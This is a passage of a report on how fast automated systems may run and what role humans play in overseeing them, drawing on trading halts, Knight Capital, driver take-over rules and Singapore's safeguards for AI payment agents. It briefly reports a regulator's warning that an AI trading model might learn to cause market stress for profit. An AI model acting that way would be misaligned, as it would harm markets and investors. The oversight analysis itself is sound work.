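A commander can check whether a deadline is self-imposed by asking what would be lost if approval came an hour later. If the target is an incoming missile, the delay would let it hit. A mobile launcher may escape, so the harm from waiting depends on how likely it is to move and what it could do next. If the target is an office building and the delay would only reduce the number of targets approved that day, the staff can take the hour and look for a more recent image.

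## Trading halts in financial markets

Financial markets have rules that pause automated trading so that people can catch up. Computers buy and sell shares within thousandths of a second, so nobody approves each trade the way some users of coding agents approve each command. Instead, exchanges suspend trading in a share, or in the whole market, when prices move too far too quickly. Regulators can choose how long these halts last. Most of the trading systems involved have been conventional algorithms that follow rules written by people, not modern AI.

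### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The fall briefly wiped about $1 trillion off the value of companies, according to the industry body SIFMA (2020). Two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed this "flash crash" in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010).

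Much of their account concerns the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m., when prices were already falling because of worries about European debt, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. The same group had once needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts, working partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time.

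The 9 percent rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within moments, bought many of the first contracts and soon sold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, although longer-term investors had not yet absorbed its earlier sales. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, and the price dropped another 1.7 percent.

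This could happen without any of these programs malfunctioning. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the transactions of every account in the E-mini in *The Flash Crash* and found that the high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell. Together, these traders and other short-term intermediaries never held more than about 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Someone checking any one of these programs that afternoon might well have found nothing wrong.

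The cause of the crash is still in dispute. In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation involving large E-mini orders placed just before the crash, according to Encyclopedia.pub.

### What five seconds can do

At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market, automatically paused trading for five seconds, as it did whenever a chain of orders was about to push the price outside a set range. By then, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. The mutual fund's program had been selling about 45 contracts a second on average, so it could have used up those orders by itself in 23 seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

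Five seconds is too short for anyone to work out why a market is collapsing, but Kirilenko and colleagues explain that traders and their programs could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, while no trades took place. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction that set one opening price for the waiting orders. In continuous trading, a seller who arrives two seconds before the next buyer has to accept whatever worse price is on offer, whereas a five-second pause lets both into the same auction. The pause also interrupts rapid reselling between machines and gives programs time to reset.

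The mutual fund's program kept selling after the pause. It sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts by about 2:51, faster than it had sold the first 35,000, while prices were rising. The market could evidently absorb the sale once there were enough buyers. In testimony that May, CME Group argued that its pause had helped the recovery, because futures stopped falling at that moment while shares kept falling. CME Group was defending its own safeguard, and we can't rule out from one event that buyers would have returned anyway, but the timing fits its explanation well.

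The share market had no common pause of this kind. Many firms' trading systems switched themselves off when prices moved past preset limits, so that staff could decide whether to go on. Staff had reasonable things to check, such as whether the price data were wrong or whether they had missed news of a catastrophe, but the market kept running while they checked. With so many firms gone, some orders could be filled only at placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and a few shares traded for a penny or for $100,000. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, and they could keep up with only some of their shares.

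By about 3 p.m., people had verified their data and most prices were back to normal. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those at 2:40 p.m. Some firms had stayed out of the market because their trades might be cancelled. A firm that buys a share and sells it on can be left with an unwanted position if an exchange cancels only one of the two trades.

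A firm that pauses alone gets time to think but withdraws its orders when the market may badly need them. If the exchange pauses everyone, prices can't fall further while people think. The 2010 report reached much the same conclusion, and exchanges introduced a common five-minute pause for individual shares that summer.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Pausing trading for everyone protects the market from a sudden shortage of buyers, but it may do little about a fault inside one firm. Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software made more than 4 million unwanted trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, and the firm lost over $460 million. The regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), describes how this happened.

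Knight was installing new code on eight servers, and a technician missed one of them. That server still contained an old function that could no longer count how many shares it had traded. When 212 customer orders arrived, the function kept sending new orders to the market long after it had filled the originals, which produced all 4 million trades.

Starting at 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned an error in the old function. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it did any damage, twice as long as the incident lasted. But Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

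After the market opened, senior employees at Knight saw a large position building up in one account. They couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, gave no automatic alert and lagged when trading was heavy. The technology staff looked for the cause while the system stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too.

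Forty-five minutes was ample time for Knight's staff to disconnect the system, but nobody had told them when they should. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance for its technology personnel on this point. Finding a fault can take hours, but stopping a system requires only a sign that something is badly wrong and someone with the authority to act on it. Unlike Wiener's machine operator, who had a working switch but no information about when to use it, Knight's staff had some of the information but no rule for when to act on it.

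An automatic limit set beforehand would have stopped the trading much sooner than any of them. Knight had given the account a limit of $2 million but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic stop at $2 million would have halted trading after about a second. Even if ordinary business had required a limit of $100 million, trading would have stopped within a minute.

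Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC called its first enforcement action under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to exchanges. Price-triggered halts are a poor substitute for such controls because a firm can ruin itself without moving the prices of most stocks it trades far enough to attract attention. The SEC's order links Knight's trading to price moves of more than 10 percent in only 37 of the 154 stocks.

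### The present American rules

Two sets of rules now apply to American shares. The first, called limit up-limit down, covers individual shares and exchange-traded funds and prevents trades outside a band around their average price over the preceding five minutes. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *SEC Approves SRO Proposals to Address Extraordinary Volatility in Individual Stocks*, the basic width is 5 percent either way for the most heavily traded shares and 10 percent for others, with wider bands for shares priced at $3 or less. The bands for heavily traded shares double near the close.

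For example, a heavily traded share with an average price of $25 has a band from $23.75 to $26.25. If the lowest price any seller is asking falls to $23.75, the share enters a "limit state", according to the LULD Plan, the exchanges' joint website for these rules. If buyers take all the shares offered at that price or the sellers withdraw within 15 seconds, normal trading continues. Otherwise, the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five minutes.

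The 15 seconds therefore separate a momentary gap in orders from a more serious imbalance. Programs can fill a gap in that time, but a person probably can't do much. Regulators added the longer pause to accommodate "more fundamental" price moves, when a share may be worth less than its band allows. Investment Executive reported in 2010 that the SEC hoped five minutes would attract new traders and let the market find a reasonable price. This is a reason to have a pause, but not a reason to choose five minutes over three or ten.

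Because the band follows a five-minute average, a share can lose far more than 5 percent over an hour without triggering a pause. The rule responds to the speed of a fall. The second set of rules, the market-wide halts, covers the size of a fall by comparing the S&P 500 with its previous closing value.

| Rule | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Limit state | A share's price reaches the edge of its band | Up to 15 seconds |
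| Single-share pause | The limit state doesn't clear | 5 minutes, or longer if needed |
| Market-wide halt, levels 1 and 2 | The S&P 500 falls 7 percent, then 13 percent | 15 minutes each |
| Market-wide halt, level 3 | The S&P 500 falls 20 percent | Rest of the day |

A fall of 7 or 13 percent after 3:25 p.m. doesn't stop trading, since the market closes at 4. The crash of 2010 did not trigger the older market-wide rules, which had higher thresholds, but it would trigger a level 1 halt today. That halt lasts fifteen minutes, which is roughly how long firms needed on the afternoon of the crash to verify their data and resume trading.

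### A delay that gives nobody time to think

The American exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds (0.00035 seconds) by sending it through a long coil of fibre-optic cable. This delay is too short for a person to notice or use. CME's five-second pause was about 14,000 times as long.

It is meant to protect slower traders from faster ones. Suppose someone has an order on IEX to sell a share at the current market price of $10.00, and the price on other exchanges rises to $10.02. A very fast trader could see the change and buy on IEX at $10.00 before the exchange updated the order. Kirilenko and colleagues describe this practice, known as "stale quote sniping", and found that high-frequency firms' E-mini trading was consistent with it. On IEX, the fast trader's order spends 350 microseconds in the cable while the exchange updates the price.

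The delay works well only because it is longer than the fastest machines' head start. A delay meant to help a human reviewer would instead need to be long enough for her to finish her review.

### When halts get in the way

On 24 August 2015, American shares opened sharply lower after heavy losses in China, and the single-share rule triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds. The price of such a fund normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They can't do this safely when they don't know what the shares are worth or can't trade them, so pausing one security could make another harder to price. Some funds fell far below the value of their holdings.

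Restarts could also cause further pauses. If a fund reopened at a price that was much too low, its new price band formed around that price, and the recovery could then hit the band's upper edge and trigger another pause. The exchanges responded to such problems by changing the procedure, which had used a fixed time limit on the assumption that the market would be ready when it ran out. Under an SEC order in the Federal Register (2017), a pause lasts until the main exchange has reopened the share through its own procedure, even if that takes more than ten minutes, and no other venue may resume trading without a price band. A commentator in Markets Media expected this to reduce repeat pauses.

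A second objection is that halts may cause the falls they are meant to interrupt. If trading halts after a 7 percent fall, investors who fear being unable to sell during the halt have a reason to sell at 6 percent, and if enough of them do, they trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled it mathematically and found that prices become much more volatile as they approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. They also report market data that support the model. In their analysis, whether a halt leaves investors better or worse off overall depends on whether they trade mostly to share risk or to speculate on mistaken beliefs.

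In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after the market fell 5 percent and closed it for the day after a 7 percent fall. On both 4 and 7 January, the market hit the first threshold, reopened, and reached the second within minutes. The authorities suspended the rule after four days of trading. Since the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry before the market closed. The American thresholds are six points apart, which should weaken this incentive but doesn't remove it.

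### The halts of March 2020

The American market-wide halts were first triggered under the present thresholds in March 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic drove down share prices. The S&P 500 fell 7 percent on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The index did not reach the second threshold, 13 percent, on any of those days.

A working group of exchanges and other market participants studied the four halts and reported in 2021 that they had worked as intended, calming the market without causing harm. It saw no need to change the thresholds or the 15 minutes. The group included the organisations that run the halts, and it had only four cases to study and no similar days without a halt to compare them with.

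Closing prices also do not show whether the halts helped. On 16 March the index closed about 12 percent down, well below the level at which trading had stopped, and on 18 March it closed about 5 percent down, above that level. Investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less in a pandemic, so a halt that gave them time to consider the news might properly have led to lower prices. A better test would be whether, after the halt, prices moved in smaller jumps and buyers and sellers offered to trade in larger amounts.

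People also faced different questions in the two kinds of crash. In 2010 firms wanted to know whether the prices were real, and they could find out in about a quarter of an hour. In 2020 nobody doubted the prices, and no halt of reasonable length would have given investors time to find out how the pandemic would develop.

### Trading with modern AI

In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund recommended that regulators and exchanges consider whether AI-driven trading requires new or modified trading halts. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and sell at the same time during market stress. The committee also said a model might learn that such stress is profitable and act to make it more likely.

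The first danger would make short pauses in particular less effective. The five-second pause in 2010 helped because buyers with a different view of the price had time to place orders. If most traders relied on models that had reached the same conclusion, the reopening auction might attract more sellers and few buyers. A longer halt would let people overrule their models, if they had another way to judge what a share was worth. This is a forecast, since markets don't yet work this way, and the crashes of 2010 and 2015 can't show how likely it is.

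## Choosing a speed and a human role for an operation

An organisation that gives work to an AI system has to decide how fast the system may run and what a person does while it runs. Researchers have published several schemes for choosing the person's role, but few help much with choosing the speed.

### Published schemes

The best-known scheme comes from research on aircraft and control rooms. *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) describes four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. A payment agent, for example, might collect invoices, compare them with orders, decide which to pay and send the money. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a bank might let the agent collect the invoices but have a clerk send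 the money.

Parasuraman and his co-authors use a ten-level scale for decisions, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the person. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer acts, and at level 7 the computer acts first and then tells the person. The scale does not set the length of the veto period. Parasuraman and his co-authors choose a level mainly by its effect on people's workload, awareness and skills, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a mistake. They also treat a lack of time as a reason for a high level of automation. For example, they accept that the machine should act by itself if a combat aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has no time to respond.

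*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives advice on request while the agent leads. An approver responds only when the agent is blocked or reaches a risky step, and an observer watches the agent and can stop it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), written by the Singapore government agency IMDA for organisations in any industry, keeps four of these roles and omits the consultant. Its approver might have to authorise a payment above a set amount or the deletion of a database. Neither document bases the choice of role on how much time the person has, so an approver could have a day or five seconds for each request.

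*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes three tiers of oversight for code that agents write in regulated industries. In the strictest tier, a person approves the agent's approach before it writes anything and approves the result before release. In the middle tier, a person approves only the release. In the lightest tier, the code is released automatically and software monitors it. A change to a bank's loan-approval threshold belongs in the strictest tier, a new screen in its mobile app belongs in the middle tier, and an extra field in an internal log belongs in the lightest.

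Kang sorts changes by their regulatory importance, how directly they affect customers, whether people can reverse them and how sensitive the data are. Time is not a criterion, although the scheme tracks how long reviews take as a check on fatigue. Kang estimates from assumed volumes that the scheme would preserve 84 to 97 percent of the agents' speed.

Gaube and colleagues propose layered oversight, in which time plays a larger part. In the real-time layer, a radiologist might correct an AI-written report on one patient. In the systemic layer, a designer might watch for a gradual decline in the system's accuracy and retrain the system. In the compliance layer, a hospital's compliance officer might order retraining based on patients' reports. Reviewing many results over days or weeks can reveal an unfairness that no single report would show, though it happens too late to protect the first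 patient from a wrong report.

### A procedure

The following procedure is original to this report, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It combines the criteria in the published schemes with the time a reviewer needs. It starts from six facts about the operation.

| Input | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Decision window | How long is it in ordinary cases and in the most urgent ones? |
| Review time | How long does a proper check take, both on average and in slow cases? |
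| Volume | How many outputs arrive in an ordinary hour and in the busiest one? |
| Reversibility | How much of the damage can people undo, how quickly and at what cost? |
| Cost of delay | What does anyone lose by waiting a minute, an hour or a day? |
| Recognisable errors | What share of planted errors do reviewers catch? |

The organisation should settle the last question first, because slowing the system won't help if reviewers miss most planted errors even when they have plenty of time. In that case, it has to give them better records, better tests or more training. If none of these works, it should plan as if no review could take place.

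If reviewers can recognise errors, the organisation can compare the time they need with the time they have.

| Does a review fit the decision window? | Can reviewers handle the volume? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A person approves each output |
| Yes | No | Slow the output, group it, filter it or add reviewers |
| No | – | Set limits beforehand, provide a safe automatic fallback and audit afterwards |
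| No, and the action is irreversible with no safe fallback | – | Do not delegate the action |

The time available for oversight has to cover both the wait for a reviewer and the review itself. A three-minute check doesn't fit in a ten-minute window if the output spends eight minutes in a queue. Reviewers therefore need some spare capacity to keep the queue short.

When each review fits the window but there are too many of them, the harm a delay would do is a good guide to the remedy. Slowing the output does little harm if nobody needs it until next week. Grouping suits outputs that raise the same question, such as 40 letters that differ only in the name and address, but checking a batch of unrelated decisions properly takes as long as checking them one by one. Filtering saves the most work if the organisation can tell risky outputs from safe ones. Adding reviewers avoids the need to tell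 them apart but costs more.

A time-limited veto is suitable only if reviewers can nearly always finish within the limit and a missed veto does little lasting harm. Otherwise, requiring approval is safer.

When people cannot review a decision in the time available, the safety of the fallback matters most. Doing nothing is often safe for software, but an air-defence battery that holds its fire may let a missile land. Audits afterwards help the organisation adjust the limits for later cases.

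Reversibility also matters when there is time for a review. If people can undo an action completely and cheaply, the organisation may prefer to check it afterwards, even though a reviewer could have approved it first. As a rough test, prior review is worthwhile if

chance of error × share of errors caught × loss nobody can recover > cost of the reviewer's time + cost of delay

This test measures harm in money, which is reasonable for a supplier's invoice but not for a decision to kill someone or withdraw a family's income. In those cases, the right to a proper decision should determine the number of reviewers.

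### A driver with ten seconds to respond

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake while the driver does something else. It limited them to 60 kilometres an hour until amendments that took effect in January 2023 allowed up to 130. Drivers may activate them only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

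When the car reaches the limits of what it can handle, it signals the driver to take over. If she does not respond, it slows down, normally in its own lane, switches on its hazard lights and stops. The car must wait at least 10 seconds after the signal starts before it begins this manoeuvre, unless the system or the vehicle has a severe failure. The driver can still take over while the car is slowing down.

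Ten seconds is longer than most drivers need to take the controls. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, and the average take-over time was about 2.7 seconds. Many of those studies used urgent situations, where people react faster. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing was wrong. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with no other task and 6.1 seconds for drivers who had been reading. The slowest response took more than 20 seconds in both conditions.

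A driver can also take the wheel before she is ready to drive well. *Transition to Manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014), another simulator study, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. The 10 seconds are therefore enough for most people to take control, but not necessarily to fully understand the traffic again.

The procedure leads to a different choice in each of three driving situations. If another car cuts in and a crash is two seconds away, the driver has no time to take over. The regulation requires the system to brake or steer by itself, within limits its makers set beforehand.

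If the lane markings disappear, drivers will usually have time to take over, but the slowest won't. If the driver doesn't take over in time, the car stops automatically. Another driver may hit a car that has stopped on a motorway, but stopping is safer than driving on without the markings.

The car can predict when it will reach the end of the permitted road, and the regulation requires it to signal early enough to stop before that point if the driver never answers. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 360 metres in 10 seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the regulation's usual maximum for this manoeuvre, takes another 9 seconds and 160 metres. The car must therefore signal at least 520 metres ahead. It could instead signal two kilometres ahead, which would give the driver almost a minute and take up only a little of her free time.

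Restricting the system to certain roads is an example of not delegating. On a street with cyclists and crossings, a driver may not have 10 seconds to take over, and stopping in the lane may not be safe. A system that relies on both the 10 seconds and the stop should not drive there.

### Singapore's guidance on financial agents

A bank that lets an AI agent make payments usually has more time than a driver, but it may have thousands of decisions to check. In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a proposal it had developed with banks and technology companies. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) explains that SAFR places a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and the resulting action. Banks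 may adapt or ignore SAFR, which is not regulatory guidance.

According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), the software at the checkpoint confirms which agent made the request, then compares the action with the bank's rules. It can deny the action, escalate it to a person, carry it out automatically or "observe" it. Fintech News Singapore explains that the software lets an observed action go ahead but flags it for monitoring. The bank can also place the checkpoint in a gateway that intercepts requests from agents the bank already uses.

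Separate guidelines that MAS issued on 7 October 2026 do set out what it expects of financial institutions. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, they take effect in two phases, in October 2027 and October 2028, and MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents. Institutions must match their controls to the risk. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that institutions should consider the consequences of poor performance and how much autonomy the system has. A bank must still decide for itself which payments to escalate and how many reviewers it needs.

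### A payment agent with invented figures

Suppose a bank's agent pays suppliers on behalf of business customers. The figures here are invented. The agent proposes 2,400 payments over an eight-hour day, or 300 an hour. A reviewer needs four minutes on average to compare a payment with the invoice and the customer's instructions, so she can check 15 an hour. She spends six hours a day reviewing and the rest on breaks, training and other work.

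Checking every payment would take 160 hours a day. Twenty reviewers at their desks throughout the day would have no time to spare. To keep reviewers busy only five-sixths of the time, the bank would need 24 desks and 32 people to cover them.

The bank instead escalates the 240 payments a day that are above $10,000, plus 60 smaller ones that go to a new supplier or a changed account number. That makes 300 payments a day to review, or 37.5 an hour. Three desks can handle 45 an hour, so the reviewers are again busy five-sixths of the time, and four people can cover the desks.

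The Erlang C formula, which extends the simple queue model to several reviewers, gives an average wait of 5.6 minutes before the review of an escalated payment begins. Including the review, the average escalated payment takes just under 10 minutes. One in a hundred takes longer than about 40 minutes, so the bank could reasonably tell customers to allow an hour.

If the bank instead sent each escalated payment after 20 minutes unless a reviewer vetoed it, about 11 percent of them, or some 34 a day, would leave the bank before anyone had finished checking them, even though 20 minutes is five times as long as the average review. This assumes reviewers work through all the payments in order. The bank should therefore hold each payment until someone approves it.

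To find out whether $10,000 is a sensible threshold, the bank can use the test for prior review. Suppose one payment in 500 is wrong, a reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors, and the bank can recover half the money from an error that gets through. A review then saves an average of

1/500 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.0008

of the payment's value, or 80 cents for every $1,000. If the reviewer's time costs $4 and the delay costs the customer $2, a review is worth its cost for payments above $7,500.

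This is lower than the bank's $10,000 threshold. Suppose 60 payments a day fall between $7,500 and $10,000. Adding them would keep the three desks busy all the time, so the bank would have to open a fourth for $480 a day. Reviewing those payments would save about $420 a day. The bank can therefore defend its threshold, although a fourth desk would also shorten the queue and help on busy days.

The break-even amount would fall from $7,500 to $3,750 if the agent used instant transfers and the bank could never recover the money. The Business Times' *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (2026) reports Menon's stricter rule that users should never give agents standing access to anything that could cause irreversible damage. A bank could follow that rule and still use the agent by letting it prepare irreversible payments but not send them.

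A threshold for single payments also doesn't limit the total. A faulty agent that sent 300 payments of $9,900 in an hour would pay out nearly $3 million without review if it used familiar accounts. The bank therefore needs automatic limits on the total paid per hour and per supplier. It must connect these limits to something that can block payments, which Knight Capital failed to do with its trading limit. In SAFR's terms, the checkpoint would deny payments above these limits, escalate the 300 and carry out most of the others automatically.

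The agent can also give reviewers more time by starting earlier. If an invoice is due on Friday, it can propose the payment on Monday and schedule it for Friday. Reviewers then have four days, and the supplier still gets the money on time. The bank could have reviewers check these payments during quiet hours and keep the fast queue for urgent ones.

### Longer reviews and busy days

The bank's plan depends on reviews averaging four minutes. If invoices become more complicated and the average rises to five, reviewers at the three desks can check only 36 payments an hour while 37.5 arrive. The backlog grows by 12 payments a day, even though the agent is no faster. A busy month-end with 25 percent more payments has a similar effect, because 375 payments a day need review and the reviewers can check only 360 at four minutes each.

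The bank should decide in advance what it will do then. It could slow the agent, delay payments that are not yet due or call in another reviewer. If it has no plan, the reviewers will probably shorten their checks. IMDA recommends monitoring how long people take to respond and how often they override an agent, which should help a bank notice shorter checks. Neither figure is enough by itself. Fewer overrides, for example, could mean a better agent or less attentive reviewers.

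Planting errors is a more direct test of reviewers. If they catch 40 of 50 planted false invoices, their true catch rate is probably between about 67 and 89 percent. If they catch only 20 percent, the break-even amount rises from $7,500 to $30,000. Many reviews would then cost more than they save, and the bank should improve its reviews before paying for more of them.

### When risk sorting fails

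Filtering is the procedure's weakest point, because nobody looks at a risky output that the filter has classed as safe. A filter can easily check the amount of a payment, but fraud is harder to recognise. For example, a criminal may impersonate a known supplier and send a new account number. If the filter checks only the supplier's name, it will treat the payment as familiar.

Kang acknowledges that the three-tier scheme fails when information about a change is wrong but the software is confident in it. The published rules can also put an irreversible change to an internal system in the lightest tier, because they check reversibility only for code that affects customers indirectly. The software is supposed to choose the strictest tier when it is unsure, but that rule applies only after changes that directly affect customers have been put in the middle tier. Anyone who adopts the scheme should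 have it check reversibility and uncertainty first.

A good record may also lead an organisation to relax its oversight too soon. Menon recommends that agents earn autonomy step by step. Kang would allow lighter oversight after at least 20 consecutive releases without a problem, if reviewers have rejected fewer than 5 percent of changes and compliance staff agree. But an agent that makes a harmful mistake in one release out of 20 on average has a 36 percent chance of completing 20 releases without a harmful mistake. An organisation would need to see about 300 consecutive releases without one to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 percent.

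Audits are slow to reveal such mistakes when errors are rare. In the payment example, 2,100 payments a day go out without review, and about four of them are wrong. If reviewers use a spare hour each day to audit 15 of these payments at random, they will find an error about once every 42 working days. The bank will probably hear about most errors from customers and suppliers first, so it should make errors easy to report.

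### When people avoid the slow system

A careful system does little good if people stop using it. Many users of coding agents have switched off permission prompts, and a business customer may also look for a faster way to pay. According to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*, MAS head Chia Der Jiun said in November 2026 that some people were giving agents their financial account logins. He advised against this because there is not enough assurance that the agents are safe.

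These people may have no better option, since many institutions don't yet have a channel for agents. MAS plans to develop a "know your agent" protocol that would let banks check whom an agent represents and what it is allowed to do. If the official channel held every $20 payment for an hour, some customers would probably keep sharing their passwords with agents, and the bank might not know that an agent was involved. An organisation should therefore count people bypassing the official channel among the drawbacks of a delay.

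Cost and delay give banks reasons to avoid human review. In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, an executive at the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 percent of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. He argues that banks should collect evidence on where reviewers catch serious problems and where they only add delay, though he accepts that a check may be necessary for accountability even if it rarely changes anything.

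That evidence can easily favour removing a check. A bank sees the cost of a review every day, but it may see a serious error only once in several years. Before removing a check because reviewers have found nothing, the bank should test whether they catch planted errors.
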